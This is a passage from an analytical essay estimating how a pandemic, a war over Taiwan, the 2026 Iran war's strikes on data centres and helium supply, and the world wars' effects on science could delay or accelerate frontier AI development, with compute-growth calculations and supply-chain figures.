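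Power stations and grid control rooms have fewer staff who can replace one another, and losing those staff would do more damage. A power failure would stop chips already in use as well as the fabs that make new ones, and it would end the remote work that helped AI researchers so much in 2020. New York's grid operator had control-room staff live at their workplace that spring to reduce the risk of losing them. Governments would try hard to protect the electricity supply, because hospitals and water systems depend on it, but they might ration power and give data centres low priority.

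AI companies would also be more exposed to a financial shock than they were in 2020. GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate it would rise more than 1,800-fold in six years, to billions of dollars, which even a large technology company would find harder to absorb. The economic damage from a deadlier disease might still be moderate. Robert Barro and two co-authors estimated that the 1918 influenza reduced output by about 6% in a typical country, roughly twice the fall in world output in 2020. But people in 1918 had fewer ways to stay at home, and if people today refused to go to work, that might harm the economy more than the disease itself.

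Illness among researchers, on the other hand, would probably matter less now that AI does part of their work.

The length of the delay would depend mostly on whether the damage outlasted the outbreak. In 1918, most deaths in any one city came within a few months. If all AI chip production stopped for six months and then resumed its earlier growth, developers would reach each level of compute about six months late, plus the time fabs needed to restart. That fits Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's assumption that most pandemics on the 1918 scale would not push transformative AI past 2043. A delay of several years would require something worse, such as repeated waves that kept workers away, the loss of irreplaceable specialists, or a long collapse in investment. An engineered pathogen could cause all of these, particularly if attackers released new strains as vaccines arrived.

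## Whether a war over Taiwan would stop or speed up frontier AI

A war over Taiwan would very probably delay frontier AI because it would threaten the island's chip factories. If the supply of new AI chips fell by 90%, the world's computing power would be about ten months behind schedule after one year and could be two and a half years behind after three. Governments could make up for most of the first year's loss by moving existing chips from other uses to the leading AI developers, but this would not cover a second year.

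### Where AI chips come from

Taiwan dominates two of the three main stages of production, making the logic dies and packaging them with memory. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at more than 90%, and most of its factories are on the island. TSMC also does most of the packaging for leading AI chips there, using a method called CoWoS that sets logic and memory side by side on a shared base. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with plans to double that by 2028. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still described the capacity as "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), so the industry has little spare packaging capacity to make up for a loss.

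The dependence extends beyond TSMC. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Fabs in other countries also use Taiwanese materials that would take years to replace.

Arizona has one working TSMC fab, which has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC aims to start making more advanced 3-nanometre chips in volume at a second fab in the second half of 2027, and still more advanced chips at a third by the end of the decade. Arizona probably still makes less than a tenth of TSMC's advanced chips. Deutscher's *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company plans 12 fabs on the site, at least two of them for packaging. But TSMC only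 began early work on the first packaging plant in 2026.

Other companies are trying to fill the gap in American chip packaging. TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement with the American packaging firm Amkor (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026), and Nvidia has paid Amkor in advance for more American capacity (Hsiao, *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*, 2026). Intel also has its own packaging technology. Until American packaging lines can handle large volumes, a war could leave Arizona with logic dies that nobody nearby can turn into finished AI chips.

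South Korea leads in memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of the revenue from high-bandwidth memory, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). The two Korean companies make most of their high-bandwidth memory at home. Losing Taiwan would still hurt the memory supply, because Micron has large factories there and SK hynix buys the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks from TSMC. Samsung makes logic chips and memory and packages them itself, so it would be the most obvious substitute.

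Japan makes few advanced logic chips, but every fab needs Japanese products. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) lists lithography machines, speciality chemicals and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to transfer a circuit's pattern onto the wafer. Japanese companies make about 90% of the most advanced photoresists.

China is strongest in ordinary DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. Its largest producer, CXMT, had 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 38% for Samsung, 29% for SK hynix and 21% for Micron, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report. China makes very little high-bandwidth memory, and its logic chips trail TSMC's. Memory makers everywhere would struggle to expand quickly, since most of their new fabs will not open until 2028.

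### How production could stop

China could halt Taiwan's fabs without attacking them, by blocking imports. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. Gas generates nearly half of its electricity, and the island stores less than two weeks' supply. The 2026 Iran war put similar pressure on gas and helium supplies, though from much further away. Advanced chips take three or four months to make, and a power cut can ruin the wafers in progress, so an interruption of a few days could mean months of lost output. Fabs could also run out of photoresist, which expires within months.

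Foreign suppliers could stop the chipmaking machines. ASML's lithography systems need constant attention. In a study for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason suggest the systems might not run properly for even a day without it. Kumar adds that ASML can reportedly disable its most advanced machines remotely, and that the Dutch government has tested the idea in simulated invasions.

Taiwan could also sabotage its own fabs. Yadav and Reason think this is more credible than blowing them up, because workers could damage a few essential parts, such as the photomasks that hold the circuit patterns, and leave the buildings standing. They doubt that a threat to destroy the fabs would deter China, whose main reasons for wanting Taiwan are political. Carrying out the threat could damage Taiwanese morale and give the United States less reason to come to the island's aid. Still, Kumar notes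 that an article in a US Army journal advocated bombing the fabs if China invades.

The United States has also considered evacuating TSMC's engineers. Yadav and Reason think an evacuation is unlikely, because someone would have to identify the irreplaceable people, who would have to be willing to return later if needed. However, it is the only one of these measures that would help the rest of the world recover, because the engineers could run fabs elsewhere. Sabotage that spared the staff and buildings would do less lasting harm than bombing, because chip designers keep copies of their designs and could order new photomasks.

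China would struggle to run captured fabs because they depend on foreign suppliers, as the think tank Defense Priorities also argued in 2022. Pham and Scholten go further and argue that this dependence helps deter an invasion, because China would have much more to gain from capturing TSMC if the company could make chips with Taiwanese inputs alone.

How much output stops depends on what China does:

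| China's action | Chips leaving Taiwan | Fuel and materials arriving | Fabs and staff | Likely interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine: its coast guard inspects or turns back some ships | Mostly continue, because chips travel by air | Arrive late and cost more | Unharmed | None, or a few months |
| Blockade: its armed forces close the ports and airspace | Stop | Stop, apart from any airlift or convoy | Intact but idle once stocks run out | The length of the blockade plus several months to restart |
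| Invasion | Stop | Stop | Bombing, sabotage, deaths and flight | Years |

A quarantine might redirect AI chips without stopping their production. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China could use limited pressure to win concessions, such as looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology. An American government that cared little about AI might see this as a way to open a market for its companies. Chinese developers would then gain, while the world's total supply of AI chips would barely change.

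A blockade would do serious damage even if it left the buildings intact. US security officials have privately warned chip executives that it could cut off Taiwan's exports, according to TechSpot. A 2022 industry report, cited by Finviz via The New York Times, estimated that a blockade could reduce American output by 11% and Chinese output by 16%. Both declines would be depressions, so AI companies could lose investors as well as chips.

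### How long recovery would take

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives two recovery estimates, 20 months and 15 years, that measure different things. The 20-month estimate covers only catching up with TSMC, and a rival could match TSMC's technology but still lack the factories to replace its volume. The 15-year estimate is for world production to recover and covers the whole Taiwanese chip industry. It assumes that other countries would have to spend trillions of dollars on fabs and tools while relearning what Taiwan's engineers know.

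The 15-year figure also dates from 2022, before TSMC made any chips in Arizona. One reader of the essay pointed this out and expected a milder slowdown now, because the first American fab is running and governments have begun to address rare earth shortages.

TSMC's Arizona project gives some idea of how long new fabs take. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) describes five years of construction before the project entered its current phase, in which one fab is profitable and increasing its output. TSMC finished the structure of the second fab in 2025, planned to start moving in equipment in late 2026, and expects volume production in the second half of 2027. That is about two years from finished structure to volume production, in peacetime and with Taiwanese engineers available, so twenty months would be quick even for equipping an existing building.

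The supply of machines sets another limit. Yadav and Reason cite a 2022 estimate that TSMC owned half of all ASML's machines. ASML has shipped more than 300 of its most advanced systems, recently about 50 a year. If TSMC still has half and loses nearly all of them, replacing them would take about three years of ASML's entire output.

But AI development could recover before the whole chip industry does. Defense Priorities notes that advanced logic made up only about 2% of the chip market, and governments could give AI chips priority over those for phones and laptops. A partial recovery in two or three years and a full one in four to seven therefore seems more plausible than either published extreme. The longer end of these ranges is more likely if Taiwan's engineers die or cannot leave, or if fighting spreads to South Korea or Japan.

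### What a year without new chips would cost

Suppose the installed stock of AI compute is 1 when the war begins and would normally triple within a year, which requires factories to add 2. If the war stops 90% of new supply, they add only 0.2, and the stock ends the year at 1.2 instead of 3. At the normal growth rate, it would have reached 1.2 after ln(1.2)/ln(3) = 0.17 years, or about two months, so the stock ends the year about ten months behind.

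More generally, let *g* be normal yearly growth and *s* the share of supply that survives. If the surviving factories keep expanding at the normal rate, then after *T* years

stock = 1 + *s*(*g*^*T* − 1)

and the delay in years is

*T* − ln(stock)/ln(*g*)

If the surviving factories cannot expand at all, the stock is only 1 + *s*(*g* − 1)*T*.

Epoch AI's measured growth rate is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that growth in 2026 would be somewhere between twofold and threefold. With 90% of new supply lost, the results are:

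| Normal growth per year | Stock after one year | Delay after one year | Delay after three years, if surviving factories expand normally | Delay after three years, if they do not expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.10 | 10 months | 27 months | 31 months |
| 3-fold | 1.20 | 10 months | 22 months | 31 months |
| 3.3-fold | 1.23 | 10 months | 21 months | 31 months |

The first year's delay depends far more on the share of supply lost than on the growth rate, which hardly affects it. At 3.3-fold growth, losing 70% of supply would cause a delay of about seven months, and losing half would cause a delay of about four. Working packaging lines in Arizona could therefore shorten the delay considerably, even if most chips still came from Taiwan.

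Chips already on their way to data centres would soften the war's effect on AI development for the first few months. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Installing the rest would have increased the number running by a quarter.

Chip wear would reduce computing capacity little in the first year of a war but could reduce it a great deal by the third. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. At 3.3-fold annual growth, about 70% of the stock is less than a year old when the war begins, so few chips would fail soon. After three years of war, almost all the pre-war chips would still be running if each lasted exactly six years, but none would be if each lasted exactly three. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its running totals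 because new deliveries normally far outnumber them, which would not hold in a long war. Owners would probably make their chips last longer by repairing old ones and taking parts from broken ones.

Better algorithms would reduce the delay. Suppose they halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. With 3.3-fold growth in hardware, effective compute would normally rise 6.6-fold in a year. With the war, it would rise about 2.5-fold (1.23 × 2), leaving developers six months behind instead of ten. After three years without any expansion in chip output, the delay would be 19 months instead of 31. These figures assume that the war does not slow research on algorithms, but it probably would, because researchers test new ideas on the same scarce chips.

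### Who would be ahead

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that this lead could survive a war because China also uses Taiwanese chips. The American government would almost certainly stop chip sales to China and pursue smugglers harder, while American developers could still buy from Intel and TSMC's Arizona fab.

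Yet China's own factories might keep working. According to the essay, an American blockade would hamper them, but only bombing would stop them. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's. The ban would hurt those companies at first but leave them less exposed to a war.

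The lead therefore depends on how fast each country can expand production at home. If American compute grew by 20% a year during the war while China's doubled each year, China would catch up in just under four years. If China's grew by only 50% a year, catching up would take almost nine. In a short war, the existing stock of compute would matter more than either country's new factories.

### Whether governments would take over computing power

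A government at war would have strong reasons to take control of AI chips. Extra money would buy few new ones, so it would be easier for the government to decide who uses the chips already running than to get more. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that five American technology companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and that AI companies still could not get enough chips.

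Giving the leading developers a larger share of the world's compute might speed them up for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Much of the rest ran social media feeds, image generators, smaller companies' models and the like. To have as much compute after a year of war as they would have had in peacetime, OpenAI and Anthropic would need about 2.7 times their normal share (3.3/1.23). That is 40% to 54% of the world's compute, which the American government could probably arrange. After two years of war without any expansion in chip output, they would need about 7.5 times their normal share, which is more than all the compute in the world.

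This buffer is also shrinking. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Within five years they would be using about 80%, so if a war began in the early 2030s, there might be hardly any spare compute left to take.

The armed forces would want some of the computing power. If they took a fifth of it for work unrelated to frontier research, the developers would fall about two more months behind. Analysing satellite images or guiding drones would probably take much less than that, but cyberattacks could take far more, because a military could run thousands of AI agents searching for weaknesses at once. Cyberattacks would also give the military a reason to pay for better general models, so some military demand would support frontier development.

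### Whether each side would attack the other's fabs and data centres

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that Chinese fabs would have a good chance of surviving a war that is not mainly about AI. The United States would be more likely to bomb them if somebody had already destroyed TSMC's fabs, though striking the Chinese mainland could lead to nuclear escalation. China could disable American fabs with cyberattacks, but the United States would probably respond with cyberattacks of its own. The paper adds that this might leave nobody making chips, which would make the larger American stock of existing chips more valuable.

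One reader thought sabotage inside the United States was a more serious danger, especially if China offered rewards for it. The author agreed that American infrastructure was extremely vulnerable but hoped fear of retaliation would restrain China.

Data centres would be tempting targets because individual companies depend heavily on a few large sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s for Anthropic at the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's running AI compute but perhaps half of Anthropic's. An attacker could therefore severely set back a leading developer by striking one site or cutting its power. The government could give the company compute elsewhere, as long as the attacks remained few.

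Fabs are better targets than data centres for an attacker who wants a lasting effect. Destroying 3% of the world's AI computing capacity would set it back by less than two weeks of normal growth, whereas a ruined fab could take years to replace. An attacker who expected advanced AI within months might still choose the data centres.

### Whether war would come before governments care about AI

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters overlook the possibility of a war starting before either the United States or China takes advanced AI seriously. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States has more compute. In another scenario, China blockades the island as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects.

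One of the *AI 2027* forecasters objected that the essay made his predicted dates look later than they were. The author apologised and conceded that a median in the early 2030s still means a 50% chance of an earlier date. Another reader replied that the correction hardly mattered if war came early. The forecasters gave at most a 27% chance of fully automated coding by January 2028, so an invasion in 2027 would still probably come first.

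Part of the argument is now out of date, because it is hard to imagine a war in which both governments ignored AI. By late 2026 the White House had issued an executive order on superintelligence, and the Council on Foreign Relations expected the United States and China to hold their first official talks on AI that September. But a war could still start for reasons other than AI. The council argues that China would want Taiwan whatever the island's economic value. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the AI race adds a motive for war, but they also expect politics to matter most.

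This makes the essay's milder outcomes less likely. Its author expected Chinese fabs to survive partly because the war might not be about AI. Leaders who already regard AI as decisive would be more willing to attack fabs, take over data centres and refuse to trade chips for peace. They might also find it harder to agree on limits. One reader argued that a war could leave the two countries with roughly equal compute, so that neither would feel able to slow down and deal with an unsafe system.

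### What evidence would settle the question

A war over Taiwan could speed up an AI milestone that was already close if governments gave the leading developers far more of the existing compute within months, but it would almost certainly delay a milestone that needed several more years of growth in chip production. Useful evidence would show how long redirecting existing chips could make up for lost production.

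The most informative figure would be the number of finished AI chips that factories can produce without Taiwan. Announcements of new fabs are a poor guide to it, because a chip also needs memory, packaging and often parts from smaller Taiwanese suppliers. A better test would be to check whether a large order can go from wafer to working server without any step in Taiwan. If half of new supply could be made this way, a complete loss of Taiwan would delay compute by about four months in the first year.

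AI companies could measure how much their research depends on new chips by giving similar teams different amounts of compute for six months and comparing their progress. If a team with a third of the usual compute made nearly as much progress, the delays calculated above would be too long. If its progress fell by two thirds, better algorithms would do little to make up for a loss of chips. AI systems now do much of the research, so results from even a few years ago may not apply.

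The second Arizona fab will show whether TSMC can repeat its first success more quickly, though only a fab that opened with few Taiwanese engineers would show how well the company's knowledge had spread. Evidence about governments will be harder to get before a war. Published plans for rationing compute, or exercises in which companies actually hand over data centres, would make a temporary speed-up in AI more credible. Without such plans, officials could spend months arguing over who gets the chips, just when redirecting them would help most.

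## What the 2026 Iran war did to data centres and chip supply

The Iran war permanently disabled several data centres and shut down about a third of the world's helium supply, yet sales of AI chips kept growing fast. This is only weak evidence that AI development would withstand a crisis, because the fighting never reached Taiwan's chip factories or the main American data centres.

### The war up to December 2026

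On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage tankers use to leave the Persian Gulf. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and in June the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum to end the war. But fighting resumed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships. In October Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen launched drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia.

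The conflict was still unresolved in early December. Tankers had just struck mines in the strait and oil cost about $95 a barrel, as Pan (2026) reported in *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*. But Gulf oil exports in November were above 80% of their pre-war level, so the blockade was far from complete by then.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March Iranian drones damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the drones damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water used to fight the fires caused more damage. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran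 claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Satellite images showed damage to two sites in Bahrain.

On 15 September, six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to AFP's *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). Its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, but data stored only at the ruined sites was lost.

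Cloud companies guard against such losses by spreading each region across several sites, called availability zones, which can take over from one another. This works well when faults are unrelated. If each of three sites had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, all three would fail in the same month only about once in a million months. That calculation no longer holds if an enemy attacks all three, because the failures are then linked. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* makes the same point about the limits of backup sites within one region. AI developers would therefore need to keep copies of their models and data much further away.

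The six months are a poor guide to how long repairs take, because Amazon had little reason to install expensive equipment where missiles were still landing. Amazon says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure but has given no date. A company whose data centres were attacked once, far from a continuing war, could probably recover faster.

Amazon could also absorb the loss easily. AWS had record revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Amazon had committed $220 billion to capital spending for the year. The damaged sites belonged to general cloud regions that opened in 2019 and 2022, and no developer was known to train frontier models there. The strikes show that a data centre can be a military target, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if a leading AI developer lost its main training site.

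### Plans for AI data centres in the Gulf

The war threatened much larger projects that were still under construction. The Emirati company G42 is leading the construction of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, was meant for OpenAI. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

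In response, Emirati officials will probably spread the later phases across the country and may put some buildings underground or inside mountains, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They are also adding missile interceptors and drone-jamming equipment. The first phase is due to continue on its original site with extra protection. G42 said in September that work was progressing as planned.

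Spreading out the campus would make it harder to destroy but may make it less useful for training. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, which is easiest when they are close together. Distance matters less for answering users' questions, since each question needs only a small group of chips. The UAE might therefore end up with a network better suited to running AI models than to training them.

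Physical protection need not be very expensive. A security company estimates that walls and shielding for servers add 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Epoch AI expects the first gigawatt to cost $37.9 billion, so protection would add $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion even if the percentage applied to the chips as well as the buildings. These figures exclude air defences and the higher returns investors may demand for building in a war zone.

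OpenAI had still not signed a lease in mid-September, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), although officials had said it would eventually take a fifth of the campus. The war is an obvious explanation but perhaps not the only one, because OpenAI has also pulled back from Stargate sites in other countries. It still does business in the UAE. On 2 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi. The most prominent was a deal to use OpenAI's systems throughout the state oil company, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). Such a software deal is much less risky for OpenAI than renting a gigawatt of computing capacity near an air base.

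Other companies kept expanding in the region. In October the Saudi company Humain added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Amazon itself plans to provide up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028. An adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while some foreign investors were carrying on and others were waiting.

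It is hard to tell how far the war has delayed the Abu Dhabi campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 200 megawatts by December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028, but its newest satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war. The developer, Khazna, said in September that it was still on track to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year.

Even a complete failure of the first gigawatt would barely affect the world's computing power. Epoch AI expects it to hold the equivalent of about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. The total sold worldwide was equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. If that total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach roughly 218 million by the end of 2027, and the cluster would account for less than 1% of it, or about three days of growth. If the total only doubled each year, losing the cluster would set it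 back about two weeks. The chips could also go to another country if the UAE were not ready for them, and the war would then have redirected AI development without delaying it.

The Gulf's money may matter more to frontier AI than its data centres do. State-backed funds in the region have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. The Abu Dhabi investor MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July, the month the ceasefire collapsed, and OpenAI was seeking more money from the region in November, although the need to pay for defence and repairs might have led governments there to stop investing.

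### Helium and gas

The greater danger to AI came from an attack in March that stopped production at Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest complex for producing natural gas and helium. Ras Laffan had supplied about a third of the world's helium, which companies separate from natural gas. Qatar has said that full repairs will take at least three years, as 财联社, a Chinese financial news agency, reported in *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026).

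Fabs use helium because it carries heat away quickly and does not react with other materials. During etching, for example, a machine bombards a silicon wafer with charged particles, and a thin layer of helium behind the wafer keeps the wafer's temperature even, because the circuits come out defective if it drifts. An executive at the chipmaker Polar told Cailian Press that 40% to 50% of the machines in a fab use helium, across hundreds of production steps, and that all the equipment would have to stop without helium.

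The price of helium for immediate delivery tripled. By October it was between $600 and $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, and analysts thought it might eventually pass its earlier peak of more than $2,000.

Helium stocks gave chipmakers some time, but a fab cannot keep a large reserve for years because liquid helium slowly evaporates and escapes, even from insulated containers. In October, some suppliers were still drawing on helium stored in deep caverns. Fabs can also capture and purify used helium. A fab that lost a third of its deliveries could make up the loss by recovering a third of the helium it uses, but the necessary equipment takes time to install.

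Chipmakers could also buy helium from other suppliers. American helium exports rose by 70% after the war began, as companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore sought supplies from the United States. Chipmakers could fairly easily absorb higher prices because helium is a small part of the cost of an advanced chip. If helium made up half a per cent of the cost of a finished wafer, tripling its price would raise that cost by only 1%.

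Buyers in other industries could not afford this as easily. Chipmakers use perhaps a quarter of the world's helium, so the two thirds of supply left after the attack was more than twice what they needed. Makers of party balloons and some industrial users would probably give up helium before AI chipmakers did. This is good evidence for one part of the resilience argument, that AI companies can outbid others for inputs they share with many industries. It does not show that they could do so for AI memory or advanced packaging, where they already buy most of the supply.

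Natural gas was a more urgent problem for Taiwan, which stores less than two weeks' supply and had been getting roughly 30% of its imports from Qatar. If its tanks held 12 days' supply and it used them only to replace the missing 30%, they would last 40 days. Taiwan therefore had weeks to find other cargoes, but it had to compete for them with every other country that had lost Qatari gas. TSMC's later results make it unlikely that the company suffered long power cuts.

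### Whether chip output fell

CBS News, in *It's not just oil*, warned at the end of March that the helium shortage could cause problems for chipmakers, and others that spring predicted that chip output would fall. TSMC said in April that it expected no near-term impact. Its third-quarter revenue was 41% higher in dollars than a year earlier. Nvidia announced in November that its quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion.

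Advanced chips take months to make, so most of those sold in April had entered production before the war. Chips sold between July and September entered production after Qatar's helium plant had closed, and a serious shortage should have begun to show in the sales figures by then.

But revenue is a rough measure of output because it also rises with prices. If TSMC had raised its average price by 10%, a 41% increase in revenue would mean only 28% more output. Worldwide revenue from ordinary memory chips rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter, according to 凤凰网, but most of the industry's new fabs will not open until 2028, so most of that increase must have come from higher prices. A shortage can even raise a manufacturer's revenue if customers are willing to pay much higher prices.

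TSMC might also have grown by more than 41% without the war, since demand was so strong that it could probably have sold any extra chips it made. But packaging capacity for AI chips was already extremely tight, so any logic dies lost to a helium shortage might otherwise have sat waiting to be packaged.

The predictions of a fall in output look wrong for 2026, and any loss too small to notice in these results was probably too small to set frontier AI back by more than weeks. Suppose the war cut the year's supply of new AI chips by 10%, in a year when the installed stock of compute would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold. The stock would instead reach 3.07 times its original size, about three weeks behind schedule.

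The helium shortage could do more harm later. Some helium production had resumed by October, but shipments were far below their pre-war level, and 财联社 questioned how long American supplies could fill the gap. If the caverns run low before Qatar finishes its repairs, chipmakers will have to rely more on recycling helium and taking it from other users.

### Applying the evidence to a larger war

The war was a mild test of the delay view, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were worried mainly about an invasion of Taiwan or a war between great powers. Their general point that a distant conflict can disrupt chipmaking held up, since an attack in Qatar sent fabs in Asia searching for helium. However, there was no visible loss of output. Anyone who forecasts a long delay from a regional war should therefore identify an input that many fabs need and companies cannot replace.

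Chipmakers replaced Qatar's helium with supplies shipped from elsewhere across open seas. A blockade of Taiwan would take away that option, and the island's gas tanks would run down in under two weeks instead of 40 days. Money would help little, because tankers couldn't deliver gas even if the world had plenty. TSMC itself would be even harder to replace.

The evidence about data centres is more useful for judging a larger war. Fairly cheap drones disabled sites belonging to one of the world's richest companies, and the sites were still offline after months of ceasefire. China or Russia could attack with many more weapons than Iran, along with cyberattacks and sabotage inside the United States. However, the damaged sites were close to Iran, while most American data centres are thousands of kilometres from any likely enemy. The successful strikes in Bahrain are therefore weak evidence of how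 many sites an attacker could destroy in Virginia or Texas.

The war has provided little support for the acceleration view so far. The American government eased limits on chip sales to the UAE in 2026, but that mainly affects where the chips go. By November the war had cost the Pentagon an estimated $48.3 billion, but there was no clear sign that it had led the United States to spend more on frontier AI. One reason may be that Iran was not a serious competitor in frontier AI. A war with China would give American leaders a much stronger reason to speed up development, and the Iran war offers almost no evidence about how they would respond.

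## What the two world wars did to scientific research

The two world wars are the clearest cases of governments using scientists to compete with serious rivals. Both wars led to important military inventions. But the First World War damaged basic science, which studies how nature works without a particular use in mind, and the Second probably lowered productivity in American factories. Some research fields grew much faster after 1945 because of wartime work, so a war can hold back a country's industry for years while speeding up particular technologies.

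### The split between Allied and Central scientists

Before 1914, scientists published in international journals and met at hundreds of congresses. The First World War divided them into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) traces the effects using papers from 160 leading journals.

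During the First World War, news of enemy research soon took much longer to arrive. Harvard library date stamps show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to get there before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Britain's *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Allied scientists then barred their former enemies from many meetings, in a boycott that formally ended in 1926, eight years after the war.

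After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from enemy countries fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Scientists kept citing enemy papers from before the war, so they probably failed to cite newer ones because they had not seen them, rather than out of hostility.

To find out whether this harmed research, Iaria and colleagues measured how much each field in each country had relied on foreign frontier work, using the papers it cited before the war. They defined frontier papers as the ones that eventually collected the most citations, and their main results use the top 1%. American biochemists relied heavily on Germany, and 32% of their frontier citations went to the enemy camp. For American biologists the figure was 6%. If losing contact with the enemy did the damage, biochemists should have suffered more:

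effect = (change in biochemists' output after 1914) − (change in biologists' output after 1914)

The subtraction removes any disruption that affected both groups equally. The full calculation, which covers 8,734 university scientists in many fields and countries, implies that scientists who relied on enemy research as much as American biochemists did published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if they had relied on it as little as the biologists did. For Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent, the loss was 55% compared with a field that used only frontier research from its own country.

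The best research suffered most. Before the war, a scientist in a field that relied on foreign frontier work had about a one in 1,000 chance each year of publishing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination. The estimated fall for a field like American biochemistry was about as large, which would wipe out that chance. This estimate is less certain than the one for ordinary papers, because the sample includes only 234 nominees. Losing access to the top 1% of papers did at least twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3% or 5%, so a few excellent papers seem to have mattered more than the general flow of research.

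The results hardly changed when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, or allowed for how badly the war had hit each country. But because the method removes the losses that everyone shared, it can only show that some scientists lost more than others, not how much science the world lost altogether.

### Young scientists and lost training

Iaria and colleagues checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that established professors did not die in unusual numbers during the First World War. The scientists who died were mostly younger, such as Henry Moseley, a British physicist who had shown how to find an element's atomic number from its X-rays. He was 27 when he died at Gallipoli in 1915. One Oxford laboratory lost five men, according to Literary Hub's *Einstein and the Devastating Effects of WWI on Science*.

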